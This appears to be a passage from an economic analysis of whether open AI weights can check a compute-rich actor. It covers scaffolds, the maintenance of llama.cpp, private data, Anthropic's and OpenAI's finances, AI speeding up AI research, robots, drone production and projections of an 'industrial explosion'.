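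But the best scaffolds often stay private. Fort admitted that his free scanner would probably miss many of the flaws that AISLE's own system had found in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* reports that Anthropic's and Google's own scaffolds beat the best open ones by 2 to 4 points on software repair. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* reports a gap of 14 to 16 points for xAI's Grok 4, but it compares xAI's scaffold with only one open scaffold, which may not have been the best available.

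A company that runs a model for millions of customers can also see where its agents fail and use those failures to improve its instructions, tools or tests. A weight holder sees only the failures from its own use. Companies rarely publish what they learn this way, so the size of the advantage is hard to judge.

Free software also needs people to maintain it. Lee, Li and Widder (2026), in *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center*, studied llama.cpp, which Georgi Gerganov started in March 2023 so that people could run Meta's LLaMA models on ordinary computers. They sorted 7,681 changes accepted over three years by the part of the software they affected, and traced the contributors' employers.

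By March 2026, llama.cpp supported 17 kinds of hardware and 104 families of models. The companies that made the models did little of this work. Among the 69 families with at least five accepted changes, the typical model developer contributed none of the changes, and model developers as a group contributed 6.7%. The project's core team contributed 34.4%, and people whose employer couldn't be identified contributed 30.2%. So a company can take credit for openness by publishing weights that other people make usable.

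Lee and colleagues argue that the benefits go largely to hardware makers and to companies that distribute models. NVIDIA's share of changes to llama.cpp's Vulkan code, which is meant to work with any maker's graphics chips, grew from almost nothing to about half by 2026, and some of its changes work only on NVIDIA chips. Independent contributors' share of all changes fell from about 65% in the project's first months to about 30%. In February 2026, Gerganov and his core team joined Hugging Face as employees. The company's site hosts most of the models that llama.cpp runs, and it influences which models people find, which file formats they use and where llama.cpp looks for downloads.

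The researchers infer these motives mainly from public statements and code, and accepted changes are a better measure of effort than of profit or control. Their preprint still contains placeholder references. "Captured" seems too strong a word where power is concerned, because the code remains free to copy and Hugging Face can't stop a federation from running software and weights it already has. The dependence matters more when a new kind of model appears, because the federation must then wait for somebody to add support or pay its own programmers to do it.

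A coalition could afford some of that work because its members can share the engineering costs, and a scaffold costs no more to write for a hundred users than for one. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) points out that these costs partly replace a provider's fees.

### How quickly weight holders can catch up

Useful scaffolding ideas can spread within weeks. Fort's free scanner appeared a week after his first article. OpenAI published its two settings on 29 July 2026, and by September ARC Prize was reporting scores from a scaffold that used the same techniques. By contrast, the gap in compute may not close, because falling prices help both sides.

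The remaining gap in scaffolds is also smaller than the gap in compute. Anthropic's 80.9% on software repair is about 1.04 times the best open result, while a thousandfold advantage in compute multiplies the work done by about four, even where returns to extra copies are poor (*a* = 0.2 in the earlier formula). Test scores aren't the same as work, but the difference between these two ratios is large. A badly chosen scaffold does much more damage. The wrong settings cut GPT-5.6 Sol's score to about a third, so a careless weight holder could lose almost as much this way as through its lack of chips.

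The gap could persist for two reasons. First, a scaffold that suits one model may not suit the next. Claude Opus 4.8 got its best score on the office tasks in Anthropic's scaffold and its worst in OpenAI's. Developers therefore get a head start with each new model, because they can tune a scaffold before publishing the weights. Second, the compute-rich actor can run automatic searches over far more scaffold designs and keep the best ones secret.

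People who understand both the technology and the organisation are harder to copy than any scaffold. A coalition that downloads a model still needs someone who knows why the payroll system works as it does, and someone who can tell a real fault from a plausible one. But the compute-rich actor doesn't have a thousand times as many of these people. Anthropic had plenty of compute, yet more than 21,000 of the possible faults that Mythos found were still waiting for an outside reviewer. Hiring reviewers takes money, and using more chips to search for faults would only add to the backlog.

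## Data, capital and reinvestment

A company that runs a model for customers earns money and collects records of how people use it. It can use both to improve the service and attract more customers, who in turn bring in more money and records.

### What private data adds

An organisation can combine its own data with a shared model in two main ways. With retrieval, software searches the organisation's records for passages relevant to a question and adds them to the prompt. This leaves the weights unchanged, and the model can use a record written that morning. With fine-tuning, the organisation changes the weights by training the model further on its own examples. Retrieval suits facts, such as who may see a pay record, while fine-tuning suits habits, such as which faults a firm treats as urgent.

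In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020), Lewis, Perez and colleagues tested a model that looked up passages in Wikipedia. It correctly answered 44.5% of a set of questions that people had typed into Google, while a much larger model, with 11 billion weights, answered 34.5% from memory. Private records could add far more than ten points, because the larger model had probably read much of the same public material in training, whereas no model has read the co-operative federation's staff handbook. Without the handbook, each copy's quality on the payroll question (q in the formula W = q × N^a) is close to zero, and extra copies can't help.

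Records of use can improve the model itself. Cursor, which sells a code editor, has a model that suggests a programmer's next edit. The model handles over 400 million requests a day and learns from which suggestions people accept. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (2025) reports that a version trained this way made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and that users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. These are the company's own figures, and a tenth of the data might have brought nearly the same gain.

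In *Old Moats for New Models*, the economists Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj describe a data network effect, in which more users produce more data, the data improves the model, and the better model attracts more users. In 2024, they thought it was too early to say whether this effect would favour large firms.

Private data can also lose its value. In 2023 Bloomberg, the financial information company, trained a model with 50 billion weights on text that was about half financial documents. Later that year Li, Chan and colleagues, in *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?*, compared Bloomberg's published scores with those of OpenAI's general models. On questions that required several steps of reasoning about financial reports, GPT-4 scored about 76% and Bloomberg's model 43%, although GPT-4 wasn't ahead on every task. Bloomberg had put its data into weights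 that a better model soon overtook. An organisation that keeps its data outside the weights, and retrieves it when needed, can use it with each new model.

### When other data will do

Private data that teaches a model how to behave often has a cheap substitute. In 2023 a Stanford team had one of OpenAI's models write 52,000 examples of instructions and answers for less than $500. The team fine-tuned the smallest version of Meta's LLaMA on these examples and called the result Alpaca. In a small blind comparison, Alpaca's answers won 90 times and the OpenAI model's answers won 89 times.

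That result made Alpaca look more capable than it was. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) found that models trained on ChatGPT's answers copied its confident style, which easily fooled human raters, but closed little of the gap in factual accuracy.

Synthetic data works better when a verifier can check it. A model can write thousands of programs, keep the ones that pass their tests and learn from those, much as DeepMind's Go program learned from games against itself. Public data can also be enough. Google DeepMind trained AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, on a public archive, and Azoulay and colleagues note that academics soon followed with a rival, RoseTTAFold.

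None of these methods can produce a fact that exists only in somebody's files. For example, a synthetic ledger won't show where a ministry sent its money.

Private data, unlike chips, can favour the smaller party. A government has tax and telephone records that no newsroom could assemble, but a union may know more about conditions in its members' factories than any AI company does. Data is also easy to copy, so one leak can give the weaker side the records it lacked, and the government can't undo the leak even with a thousand times as many chips.

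### From deployment to revenue to chips

Money is harder to copy. Customers pay a company to run a model, and the company spends the revenue on chips. The chips let it serve more customers and train better models. Anthropic described this cycle in unusual detail in its October 2026 prospectus for a planned public share sale. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) took these figures from the prospectus and estimated the amount for research.

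| Anthropic | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.16 billion | $16.29 billion |
| Total spending on compute and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
| Compute for serving customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion |
| Compute for training, research and internal use (at least) | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion |
| Share of revenue left after serving costs | 12% | 85% |

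In the first half of 2026, customers paid Anthropic almost seven dollars for every dollar it spent on serving them. About two-thirds of the company's compute spending went to training, research and its own use of Claude. A newsroom that uses an open-weight model to check a ministry earns nothing from the ministry and has to get the money for compute from readers or donors.

Even so, the cycle doesn't yet pay for itself. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest compute contracts would cost an average of about $103 billion a year once suppliers deliver the hardware. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, put the company's revenue for that quarter at $17 billion, or $68 billion a year at the same pace. The company had also returned to an operating loss.

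Investors make up the difference. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculated that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it. Its IPO could raise up to $100 billion more, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026).

OpenAI depends on investors much more. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) reported that it lost $10.9 billion on revenue of $10 billion in the third quarter. Its annualised revenue then stayed at about $50 billion for two months, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reported that its quarterly performance was nearly 20% below the company's projections.

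The firms that own most of the chips can draw on older businesses, but AI is absorbing their cash too. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent more than $210 billion on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). The Turkish article *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* (2026) reported that the four companies' capital spending over nine months was $496.7 billion, compared with $498 billion in cash from their operations.

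The four companies together lost almost $900 billion in market value after the third-quarter results, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which relayed a Financial Times report. Google's managers had admitted that its AI answers and Gemini chatbot don't yet earn as much from advertising as ordinary search links. More deployment therefore doesn't guarantee more revenue, and the largest fleets could grow much more slowly if investors lose patience. A government acting as the compute-rich party wouldn't face this limit, because it can pay for chips out of taxes.

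### Three years of unequal growth

Suppose the compute-rich actor reinvests enough to quadruple its compute every year, while the coalition of weight holders manages to double its own. After t years the ratio is

R = 1,000 × (4 ÷ 2)^t

so it doubles every year. The last two columns of the table apply the earlier formula, in which the actor's advantage in useful work is R^a and a measures the returns to adding copies.

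| Year | Coalition's copies | Actor's copies | R | Advantage if a = 1 | Advantage if a = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 4.0 |
| 1 | 200 | 400,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 4.6 |
| 2 | 400 | 1.6 million | 4,000 | 4,000 | 5.3 |
| 3 | 800 | 6.4 million | 8,000 | 8,000 | 6.0 |

R rises eightfold in three years. The actor's advantage also rises eightfold on work that divides perfectly, such as reading everybody's messages, but by only 50% on a connected project where extra copies add little. Over the same period, the coalition becomes able to take on eight times as many investigations.

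Fourfold annual growth in compute is hard to sustain. If spending keeps rising at the 84% a year that Fitzgerald reported, each dollar must also buy about 2.2 times as much compute every year (4 ÷ 1.84). But at that rate, a coalition could double its compute each year without increasing its budget, as long as sellers passed the savings on. Sellers did not do so in 2026, when GPU rents rose.

### Why equal weights may not stay equal

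So far both sides have run the same model for all three years. The compute-rich actor has little reason to stay with that model, since it can use its chips to train a successor and keep the weights private.

Even a modest gain in model quality can outweigh a large number of extra chips. If each copy of the successor is three times as good and a is 0.2, the coalition would need 243 times as many copies of the old model to compensate (3^5 = 243). The actor's sixfold advantage in the third year would become 18-fold. The weights matter more when the returns to extra copies are lower, so a better private model does the most damage on tasks where the coalition had been keeping up.

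The coalition can fine-tune the model it has. Meta's original LLaMA leaked online in March 2023, a week after the company began accepting requests for access, and within a month outsiders had produced chatbots and versions small enough to run on ordinary computers. Azoulay and colleagues found that 30% of the language models startups and academics introduced by the end of that year were derived from LLaMA. But all of these derivatives relied on Meta's pre-training. In 2024 Meta was assembling 350,000 H100s, worth about $10 billion at retail prices, to train its next models. Azoulay and colleagues pointed out that even if Meta published those models, it would still control the machines and therefore the training of later ones.

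Outsiders also know less than they used to about how developers make open models. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, studied 2.2 billion downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Models whose developers had disclosed the training data accounted for 79.3% of downloads in 2022 and 39% in 2025. A group without that data can run and adapt a model, but to build a better one it would have to guess at much of how the original was made.

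Equality therefore lasts only while somebody keeps publishing good new weights. The software developer Martin Alderson doubted that this would continue. In *Open weights are quietly closing up*, he observed that Meta had kept its Muse Spark models private and that Alibaba was releasing some models only through its own paid service. Moonshot had added a condition to the licence for Kimi K2.6 that required very large users to display the model's name. DeepSeek, however, had loosened its terms.

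Since he wrote, Meta has released open weights again and Amazon has released Ergo. Companies that sell chips and servers have a lasting commercial reason to publish open weights. Hugging Face (2026) named NVIDIA as the strongest contributor of new open material among the big technology companies. A weight holder can probably count on these companies for new models, but the companies would gain nothing by making chips less necessary.

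### Whether AI speeds up AI research

The gap could widen much faster if AI systems did most of the work of improving AI. Mowshowitz interprets this, "closing the loop," as Anthropic's core business plan, and the company claims in its prospectus that it would lose to its rivals if it failed to do this. Companies write prospectuses to attract investors, so the claim needs outside evidence.

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) provided a clear early measurement of AI models improving the process used to train their successors. In this system, Gemini models write variations on a program, test them and build on the best. It found a way to speed up one important operation in Gemini's own training by 23%, which shortened the whole training run by 1%.

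For such a loop to sustain itself, each gain has to lead to another at least as large. Call the first gain g, and suppose that each round brings r times the gain of the round before. If r is less than 1, all the rounds together add up to

g ÷ (1 − r)

If the first round of reinvestment yields a 10% gain and each later round yields r times the gain of the one before, the total depends on r. With r at 0.5, the gains add up to no more than 20%, however many rounds there are. With r at 0.9, the limit is 100%. If r is 1 or more, there is no limit. Published estimates of the returns to AI research are too uncertain to show whether r is below 1.

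One piece of evidence against a self-sustaining loop is that people can badly misjudge how much AI helps them. In 2025 METR gave 16 experienced programmers 246 tasks on software they knew well and let them use AI on a randomly chosen half. They took 19% longer with AI, yet afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster. The tools have improved a great deal since, so the slowdown result is out of date, but staff surveys remain a poor measure of progress.

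Research needs experiments, and experiments need chips. If writing code takes 30% of a project's time and running experiments takes the rest, a model that wrote the code instantly would finish the project only about 1.4 times as fast. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, looked for this limit in data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. In one of their two economic models, researchers and compute could substitute for each other. In the second, which accounted for the growing size of frontier experiments, researchers and compute were of little use without each other. Data from so few companies isn't enough to show which model is right.

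An actor with more compute has the advantage whether or not copies of a model can replace experiments, because it can run more of either. Others with the same weights would have equally able AI researchers but far less compute for them to work with. They would fall behind, but how fast is uncertain.

### Open models that rest on closed resources

Azoulay and colleagues reached a similar view of the market by applying Teece's theory of complementary assets. They first asked whether AI companies could keep their know-how to themselves. Patents protect little because researchers have published the basic methods. Secrecy and craft skill protect more, but they expected this protection to weaken as engineers changed jobs. They treated the LLaMA leak as a natural experiment that showed how little control a developer has once its weights leak.

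The economists then asked who controls the six things they thought a model needs: the computing environment for training, the means of serving a model to users, safety procedures, benchmarks, non-public training data and data network effects. Large firms already held most of these. The economists predicted that a few companies would dominate the making of general models, while startups would build applications on top of them, as they do for smartphones. The leak supported them in one respect, since hundreds of new models did not stop people from adopting the closed products of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

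They thought one "rogue" giant might prevent this by giving its models away to strengthen its other businesses. Google did something similar with Android, which kept iPhone prices somewhat in check but didn't bring many new companies into the market for phone operating systems. They preferred that governments help small firms and universities share the expensive assets.

In *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters* (*Nature*, 2024), Widder, Whittaker and West divided AI into models, data, labour, software frameworks and computing power. Opening the model lets people inspect it, reuse it and build on it, but it doesn't open the data, pay the workers who label that data or supply the chips. They also argued that free frameworks such as Meta's PyTorch and Google's TensorFlow benefit the companies behind them, which can absorb what outsiders build. They concluded that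 openness alone does not disturb the concentration of power, and that companies often use the word "open" in lobbying that increases it.

The point about frameworks is the weakest here. Anyone can copy PyTorch, and Meta transferred it to an independent foundation in 2022. A company that shapes a free tool has influence over its users, but much less than a company that can switch off their servers. The point about computing power is stronger, and it doesn't depend on anyone's motives.

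The download data partly contradicts the economists' prediction. Google, Meta and OpenAI accounted for 40% to 60% of downloads before late 2022, but their share then fell sharply, according to Longpre and colleagues. Among models less than a year old in August 2025, Chinese developers had 17.1% of downloads and American ones 15.8%, while people with no known affiliation had 33.8%. Groups that compress or repackage other developers' models had also become important. One of them, LM Studio's community, had 16.4%.

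But a download by a student counts the same as one by a company that runs the model on a thousand servers. Four of the study's authors also worked at Hugging Face, which has an interest in showing that its site spreads power. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser and an advocate of open AI, estimated that open models account for about a third of use but only 4% of revenue. Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* puts the share of use at 20%, citing the same Mozilla report. Either way, the makers of open models receive little of the money that pays for the next generation of chips.

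### Leaving as a check on prices

Low revenue may also be a sign that open models are holding down the price of closed ones. Alderson argued that a cheap alternative restrains prices even when few customers switch, because the rest could. He thought a huge number of people would move to open models, especially for less demanding work, if the leading laboratories raised their prices fivefold overnight. He counted dozens of companies that host open models, generally for less than a tenth of what closed models cost per token.

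According to Mozilla, the price of performance comparable to GPT-4's fell from about $20 per million tokens to $0.40 in the three years to mid-2026 (Business Standard, 2026). Mozilla attributed much of the drop to open models, saying the releases of Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek's models forced other companies to respond. But better chips and software would have cut prices anyway, and Mozilla's figures don't separate the causes.

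Anthropic's accounts suggest that the restraint is weak at the top of the market. It kept 85% of its revenue after serving costs while customers could choose from many free models. Buyers were paying for higher quality, and Anthropic also said that demand exceeded its compute. Galbraith thought countervailing power failed under such conditions. Anthropic did lower the cost of typical tasks in September 2026, but said it preserved its margins. OpenAI made price cuts that The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) called aggressive. Rivalry between the two companies may explain these cuts just as well as open weights do.

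Alderson compared open models to generic drugs, which lower the price of branded drugs. Azoulay and colleagues had made the opposite point with synthetic insulin. Its original patents expired more than twenty years ago, but Eli Lilly and Novo Nordisk still dominate the market through their brands and distribution. The better comparison depends on how many companies can deliver the product, which for AI means how many can host a model.

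Suppose three companies owned nearly all the hosting and kept their prices in step. A customer who left would have to run the model alone, on chips that were often idle. By the earlier estimates, a token costs 1.7 times as much on a half-full rack as on a full one, and about seven times as much on a rack that is a tenth full. The hosts could therefore charge a hospital group with steady demand up to about 1.7 times the full-rack cost before it left, and a newsroom with little demand nearly seven times that cost. Staff would make running a model alone more expensive still. Open weights would still protect large buyers fairly well but would protect small ones poorly.

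The protection would weaken further if the hosts also owned the chips that the hospital group hoped to rent, because they could raise the rent too. A similar overlap already exists. Hindustan Times reported that Amazon and Google invest in Anthropic and, along with Microsoft, sell it computing power, resell Claude and compete with it. A customer who switches from Claude to Ergo on Amazon's servers reduces Anthropic's revenue but still pays Amazon.

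Besides price, political pressure is a reason to want another host. A government that disliked a newsroom's investigation could press the newsroom's host to close its account. With nine independent hosts for the same weights, the newsroom could be running the model again the next day. Three hosts under one government's jurisdiction would offer much less protection. With a closed model, the government would have far fewer sellers to pressure. A newsroom that owned even one server could keep running the weights it had already downloaded, whatever the hosts decided.

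## Robots, factories and weapons

A newsroom that runs a model on its own server can act as a check on a ministry because its work is reading and publishing. Occupying a building, making steel or stopping a crowd takes people or machines on site. A model can contribute to these tasks only by sending signals to a machine or instructions to a person. An actor with plenty of compute but no such machines therefore has to buy some, hire people, or break into someone else's machines.

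Machines spread much more slowly than weights. Anyone can download Ergo's 626 GB file, and Amazon still has its copy. Each additional robot arm needs its own steel, motors and gearboxes and a factory to assemble them, and it can work in only one place at a time. An attack drone usually destroys itself when it hits its target, so an army has to keep replacing its stock.

### What it takes to control a robot

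For decades, engineers programmed every movement of a factory robot in advance, because the machine could neither see nor plan. Newer vision-language-action models take camera images and an instruction, such as "put the cup in the sink", and produce movements for the robot's joints. Robots trained on recordings of people steering them can now fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes with ordinary cameras and simple grippers, according to *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* by Binder (2026), a researcher at the charitable funder Coefficient Giving.

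Some of these models have open weights. In 2024, researchers from Stanford, Berkeley and other institutions released OpenVLA, which has 7 billion weights and learned from about 970,000 recorded demonstrations on many kinds of robot. In the team's own tests on 29 tasks, it succeeded more often than a closed Google model about eight times its size. It runs on one high-end gaming GPU, making about six decisions a second. Physical Intelligence, an American robotics company, published the weights of its π0 model in 2025. π0 also runs on a single gaming GPU, so a workshop can control a robot with either model without a data centre.

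But a downloaded model often fails on an unfamiliar robot because the arm has different joints or the camera sits at a different angle. OpenVLA works without further training only on robots and settings like those in its training data. For anything else, the user has to steer the robot through the task, record the movements and fine-tune the model on them. In the OpenVLA paper, this took 10 to 150 demonstrations per task and 10 to 15 hours on one data-centre GPU. Physical Intelligence found that 1 to 20 hours of recordings were enough to fine-tune π0 for a variety of tasks, but warned that some attempts to adapt it to other robots would fail. Even on familiar robots, OpenVLA usually succeeded less than 90% of the time, which is too unreliable for an unattended production line.

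Adapting a model is cheap for someone who already has the robot. But the most useful data comes from running one's own robots, and each new task takes robot time, so the owner of a large fleet can collect demonstrations much faster than the owner of one arm.

### The scarcer of machines and compute

A robot needs both a body and a controller, and a surplus of one can't make up for a shortage of the other. A minimum rule expresses this:

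physical output = p × min(H, C ÷ c)

H and C are the machine-hours and GPU-hours a party has in a day. Controlling a machine for an hour takes c GPU-hours, so the party's chips can control C ÷ c machine-hours. Min picks the smaller of H and C ÷ c, and p is what a machine produces in an hour.

Suppose the coalition has 100 GPUs and the compute-rich actor has 100,000. Each side owns 50 identical robots that can work 20 hours a day, or 1,000 machine-hours. The table compares two jobs. Packing boxes takes one GPU per robot, about what OpenVLA needs. Dismantling unfamiliar machinery takes 100 per robot, because the controller simulates many possible moves before it makes one.

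| Job | Machine-hours the coalition's chips can control | Coalition's actual machine-hours | Machine-hours the actor's chips can control | Actor's actual machine-hours | Actor's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packing boxes (c = 1) | 2,400 | 1,000 | 2.4 million | 1,000 | None |
| Dismantling machinery (c = 100) | 24 | 24 | 24,000 | 1,000 | About 42 times |

In the first job, both sides run out of robots, and the actor's other 99,950 GPUs have nothing to control. In the second, the coalition can keep only about one robot busy, while the actor uses all 50. The actor's advantage is still less than a thousandfold, because it would need 1,200 robots to use all its GPUs.

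The second job would also be expensive. At the October rental price of $2.74 an hour for an H100, a hundred GPUs would cost $274 for each hour a robot worked. Few civilian jobs are worth that much, though an army might pay it for a machine that has to get past an enemy's defences.

The rule leaves out two things. Extra compute might raise p, for example if it is used to plan a better factory layout, so the actor's spare chips could still be of some use. People can also control machines. Operators have handled radioactive material by remote control since the late 1940s, as Binder pointed out, so a coalition with few chips and many volunteers could steer its robots by hand.

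Controlling a robot takes little compute, so the worldwide shortage of robots looks much more serious than the shortage of chips. Epoch AI estimated that Google had the equivalent of about 5 million H100s at the end of 2025, and the world's factories had about 5 million industrial robots. Google could have assigned the equivalent of one H100 to each robot, but others owned almost all of them.

### Where the machines are

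The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), a trade body, counts the robots that factories install and use. According to IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, the total in use grew 9% in 2025 and had more than doubled in seven years. In the table, the shares for countries other than China are IFR's figures divided by a world total of about 600,000.

| Country | Industrial robots installed in 2025 | Change from 2024 | Share of world installations |
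|---|---|---|---|
| China | 354,000 | +20% | 59% |
| United States | about 38,500 | +12% | 6% |
| Japan | 36,219 | −19% | 6% |
| South Korea | 30,000 | −1% | 5% |
| Germany | under 25,000 | −8% | 4% |
| India | about 10,500 | +15% | 2% |

Five American companies owned about 14 times as much AI compute as all Chinese companies combined, but China installed about nine times as many robots as the United States. China also has the largest stock of robots, around 2 million, which is about 4.5 times Japan's, according to The Robot Report. However, it trails several other countries in robots per 10,000 employees. South Korea has the most, at 1,220, followed by Singapore with 818 and Germany with 449, by IFR's count. IFR expected factories worldwide to install 655,000 robots in 2026.

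These counts exaggerate how many machines an AI system could put to new uses, because most industrial robots still repeat fixed movements. Humanoid robots are meant to be more flexible, but there are far fewer of them. According to Omdia figures cited by Fortune (2026), companies shipped just over 13,000 in 2025, including more than 5,000 each from the Chinese makers AGIBOT and Unitree and at most a few hundred each from the American companies Tesla and Figure AI.

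Shipments in the first half of 2026 alone exceeded that total, although market researchers' estimates differ. TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* (2026) cited an estimate of 19,100, and UDN's *IDC上半年全球人形機器人出貨量近2.5萬台* cited one of nearly 25,000. China's share in the higher estimate was 77.9%, according to TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026), compared with 97% in the lower one, so the researchers probably define China's share differently.

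Few of these robots do ordinary work. Counterpoint Research (2026) counted about 22,000 and found that more than 60% went to entertainment, research and the production of training data. Only 13%, or fewer than 3,000, went to manufacturing, while factories probably installed about 300,000 ordinary industrial robots in the same six months.

Military drones show an even wider gap between compute and machines. Ukraine owns very little AI compute, but it makes millions of first-person-view drones a year. A pilot steers these small aircraft through a camera, often into a target. According to Stone's *Pentagon says US industry still years from matching Ukraine's wartime drone output*, Travis Metz, who runs the Pentagon's Drone Dominance Program, expected Ukraine to make six to seven million in 2026, while his own programme would have ordered just under 200,000 in total by February 2027. In June,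 RTTNews' *War Department Buys 30000 Drones, Ordering 60,000 More* (2026) reported that the first 30,000 were arriving.

Ukrainian figures are higher than Metz's. Yegor Firsov, a soldier and former member of parliament, expected Ukraine to make eight to nine million first-person-view drones in 2026 (UA.News, *Ukraine could produce up to 9 million FPV drones this year*, 2026). President Zelensky said in July that Ukraine was making 10 million drones a year and aimed for 20 million (Struck-Feshchenko, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*, 2026). A government at war has reasons to exaggerate, and these totals may cover different kinds of drone.

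The direction is clearer than the level. Ukraine's procurement agency received almost 3.7 times as many drones as in the same period of 2025, according to Powers (2026), in *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry*. (The headline overstates this, since 3.7 times as many is a rise of 270%, and deliveries to one agency aren't the same as national production.)

Part of America's difficulty is getting parts. Metz thought that the vast majority of drones bought in an earlier phase of his programme contained Chinese motors, which the rules now ban. An AI model could help design an American replacement, but somebody would still have to build the factory. The programme is requiring Ukrainian companies competing for its orders to set up production in the United States. Weight holders who wanted their own drones would also depend on suppliers, and they would not have the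 Pentagon's $1.1 billion.

### Could AI build the machines?

The shortage of machines might not last. Researchers at Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, use the term "industrial explosion" for growth in which AI and robots build more factories and robots, which then build still more. Today the supply of workers limits such growth, because a company that doubles its machines also needs people to run them. If robots could do all the work, that limit would disappear.

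*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses the return on investing in robots to estimate how fast this process could go. If a robot earns back its price within months, its owner can use the earnings to buy another, so the number of robots could double in months even without outside money. With outside investment, the limit would be how fast factories could build them.

Binder estimated that a $30,000 robot doing work that would otherwise cost $30 an hour pays for itself after 1,000 hours, or about six weeks if it works around the clock. If it replaced one person's 40-hour week, it would take 25 weeks. Both figures leave out the cost of repairs and control. Using one GPU to control each robot would add little to the cost, but with a hundred GPUs per robot, the owner would lose money every hour.

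To estimate the growth of a whole economy, Binder used American government tables that record what each of 402 industries bought from the others in 2017. A steel mill, for example, buys ore, electricity and machinery. He assumed that AI could do all human work, replaced the workers with robots and chips, and calculated the fastest rate at which such an economy could reproduce all its own inputs. In his model, output doubled roughly every year, or every 20 months if the economy's owners reinvested only half of what it made.

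Other estimates are much faster. In the Forethought podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss a case for physical output doubling every week. They describe three phases, in which AI first directs human workers, then machines reproduce themselves without people, and finally manufacturers place individual atoms precisely, which nobody can currently do on an industrial scale. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* cites duckweed, which can double its mass in under 48 hours, as evidence that fast copying is physically possible. But duckweed takes what it needs from the water around it, while a robot needs refined metals and chips.

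These differences in speed determine how large a lead an early start gives. If two economies both double their output every d years but one starts T years earlier, the leader produces 2^(T ÷ d) times as much. A thousandfold lead requires a head start of about ten doubling times.

| Doubling time | Source of the figure | Lead from a two-year head start | Head start needed for a thousandfold lead |
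|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | Binder, electricity early in the boom | 1.4 times | 40 years |
| 2 years | Binder, roughly, without fossil fuels | 2 times | 20 years |
| 1 year | Binder, main estimate | 4 times | 10 years |
| 1 week | Case discussed by Davidson and MacAskill | More than the Earth could hold | 10 weeks |

A short lead in AI would quickly produce overwhelming physical power at the weekly rate, but not at Binder's. A country's existing machines also matter. China's ninefold lead in robot installations equals a little over three doublings, or about three years at Binder's main rate, if those factories could switch to building the new machines. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chan (2026) told Congress that American companies had the best robot-control models but might struggle to match China's scale of production. Davidson and MacAskill ask whether an authoritarian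 state could lose the race to advanced AI and still win the industrial one.

### Materials, energy and construction time

Binder used the same tables to answer the usual physical objections. Mining is only about 1% of output, so even large increases in its cost would barely slow growth. Cheap oil would run out after output had grown severalfold, and an economy that stopped burning fossil fuels would double closer to every two years than every one. After allowing for the time it takes to build factories, Binder still estimated a doubling time well under two years.

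The start would be slower. Few autonomous robots exist, and the machine tools needed to make them are scarce, so Binder expected total production to take several years to double. Electricity would take about four years to double and another two years to double again. China is better placed here as well. It added more than 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025, according to Chan, while American AI companies were warning of an energy shortage.

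Binder's treatment of chips is less convincing. He found that a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would barely affect growth, but a high price is a different problem from having no supplier. Chan described Chinese chipmakers struggling because the Dutch company ASML is barred from selling them its most advanced lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on chips. Tables of average purchases can't show that a whole industry depends on one company's equipment. Under the minimum rule, such a shortage would limit both the machines and the compute that controls them.

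The largest assumption is that AI can do all human work, and Binder wrote that current systems aren't close to this. But he answered the objection that AI might be unable to do a few tasks. If people still had to do one task in twenty, workers freed from the other nineteen could move to it, and production could grow twentyfold before labour ran short again. That works only if those workers can learn the remaining tasks.

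### Who would own the output

Whoever owns the robots owns what they make, unless taxes or contracts give others a share. Suppose a co-operative has 50 robots and a company has 50,000, all running the same open control model. Each robot produces the same amount, but the company ends up with a thousand times as many goods and can turn more of them into new robots. If the control model were closed, the maker of the co-operative's robots could charge for every hour of work or cut the co-operative off. Open weights protect the co-operative from this, but they don't help people who have no robots.

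Full automation would also remove the countervailing power that Galbraith's steelworkers had, because nobody could gain anything by refusing to work. Binder made a similar point about governments, which have always needed citizens as taxpayers and soldiers. He compared an automated state to one that lives on oil revenue and can ignore its people. Robots would give the automated state both income and the means of force.

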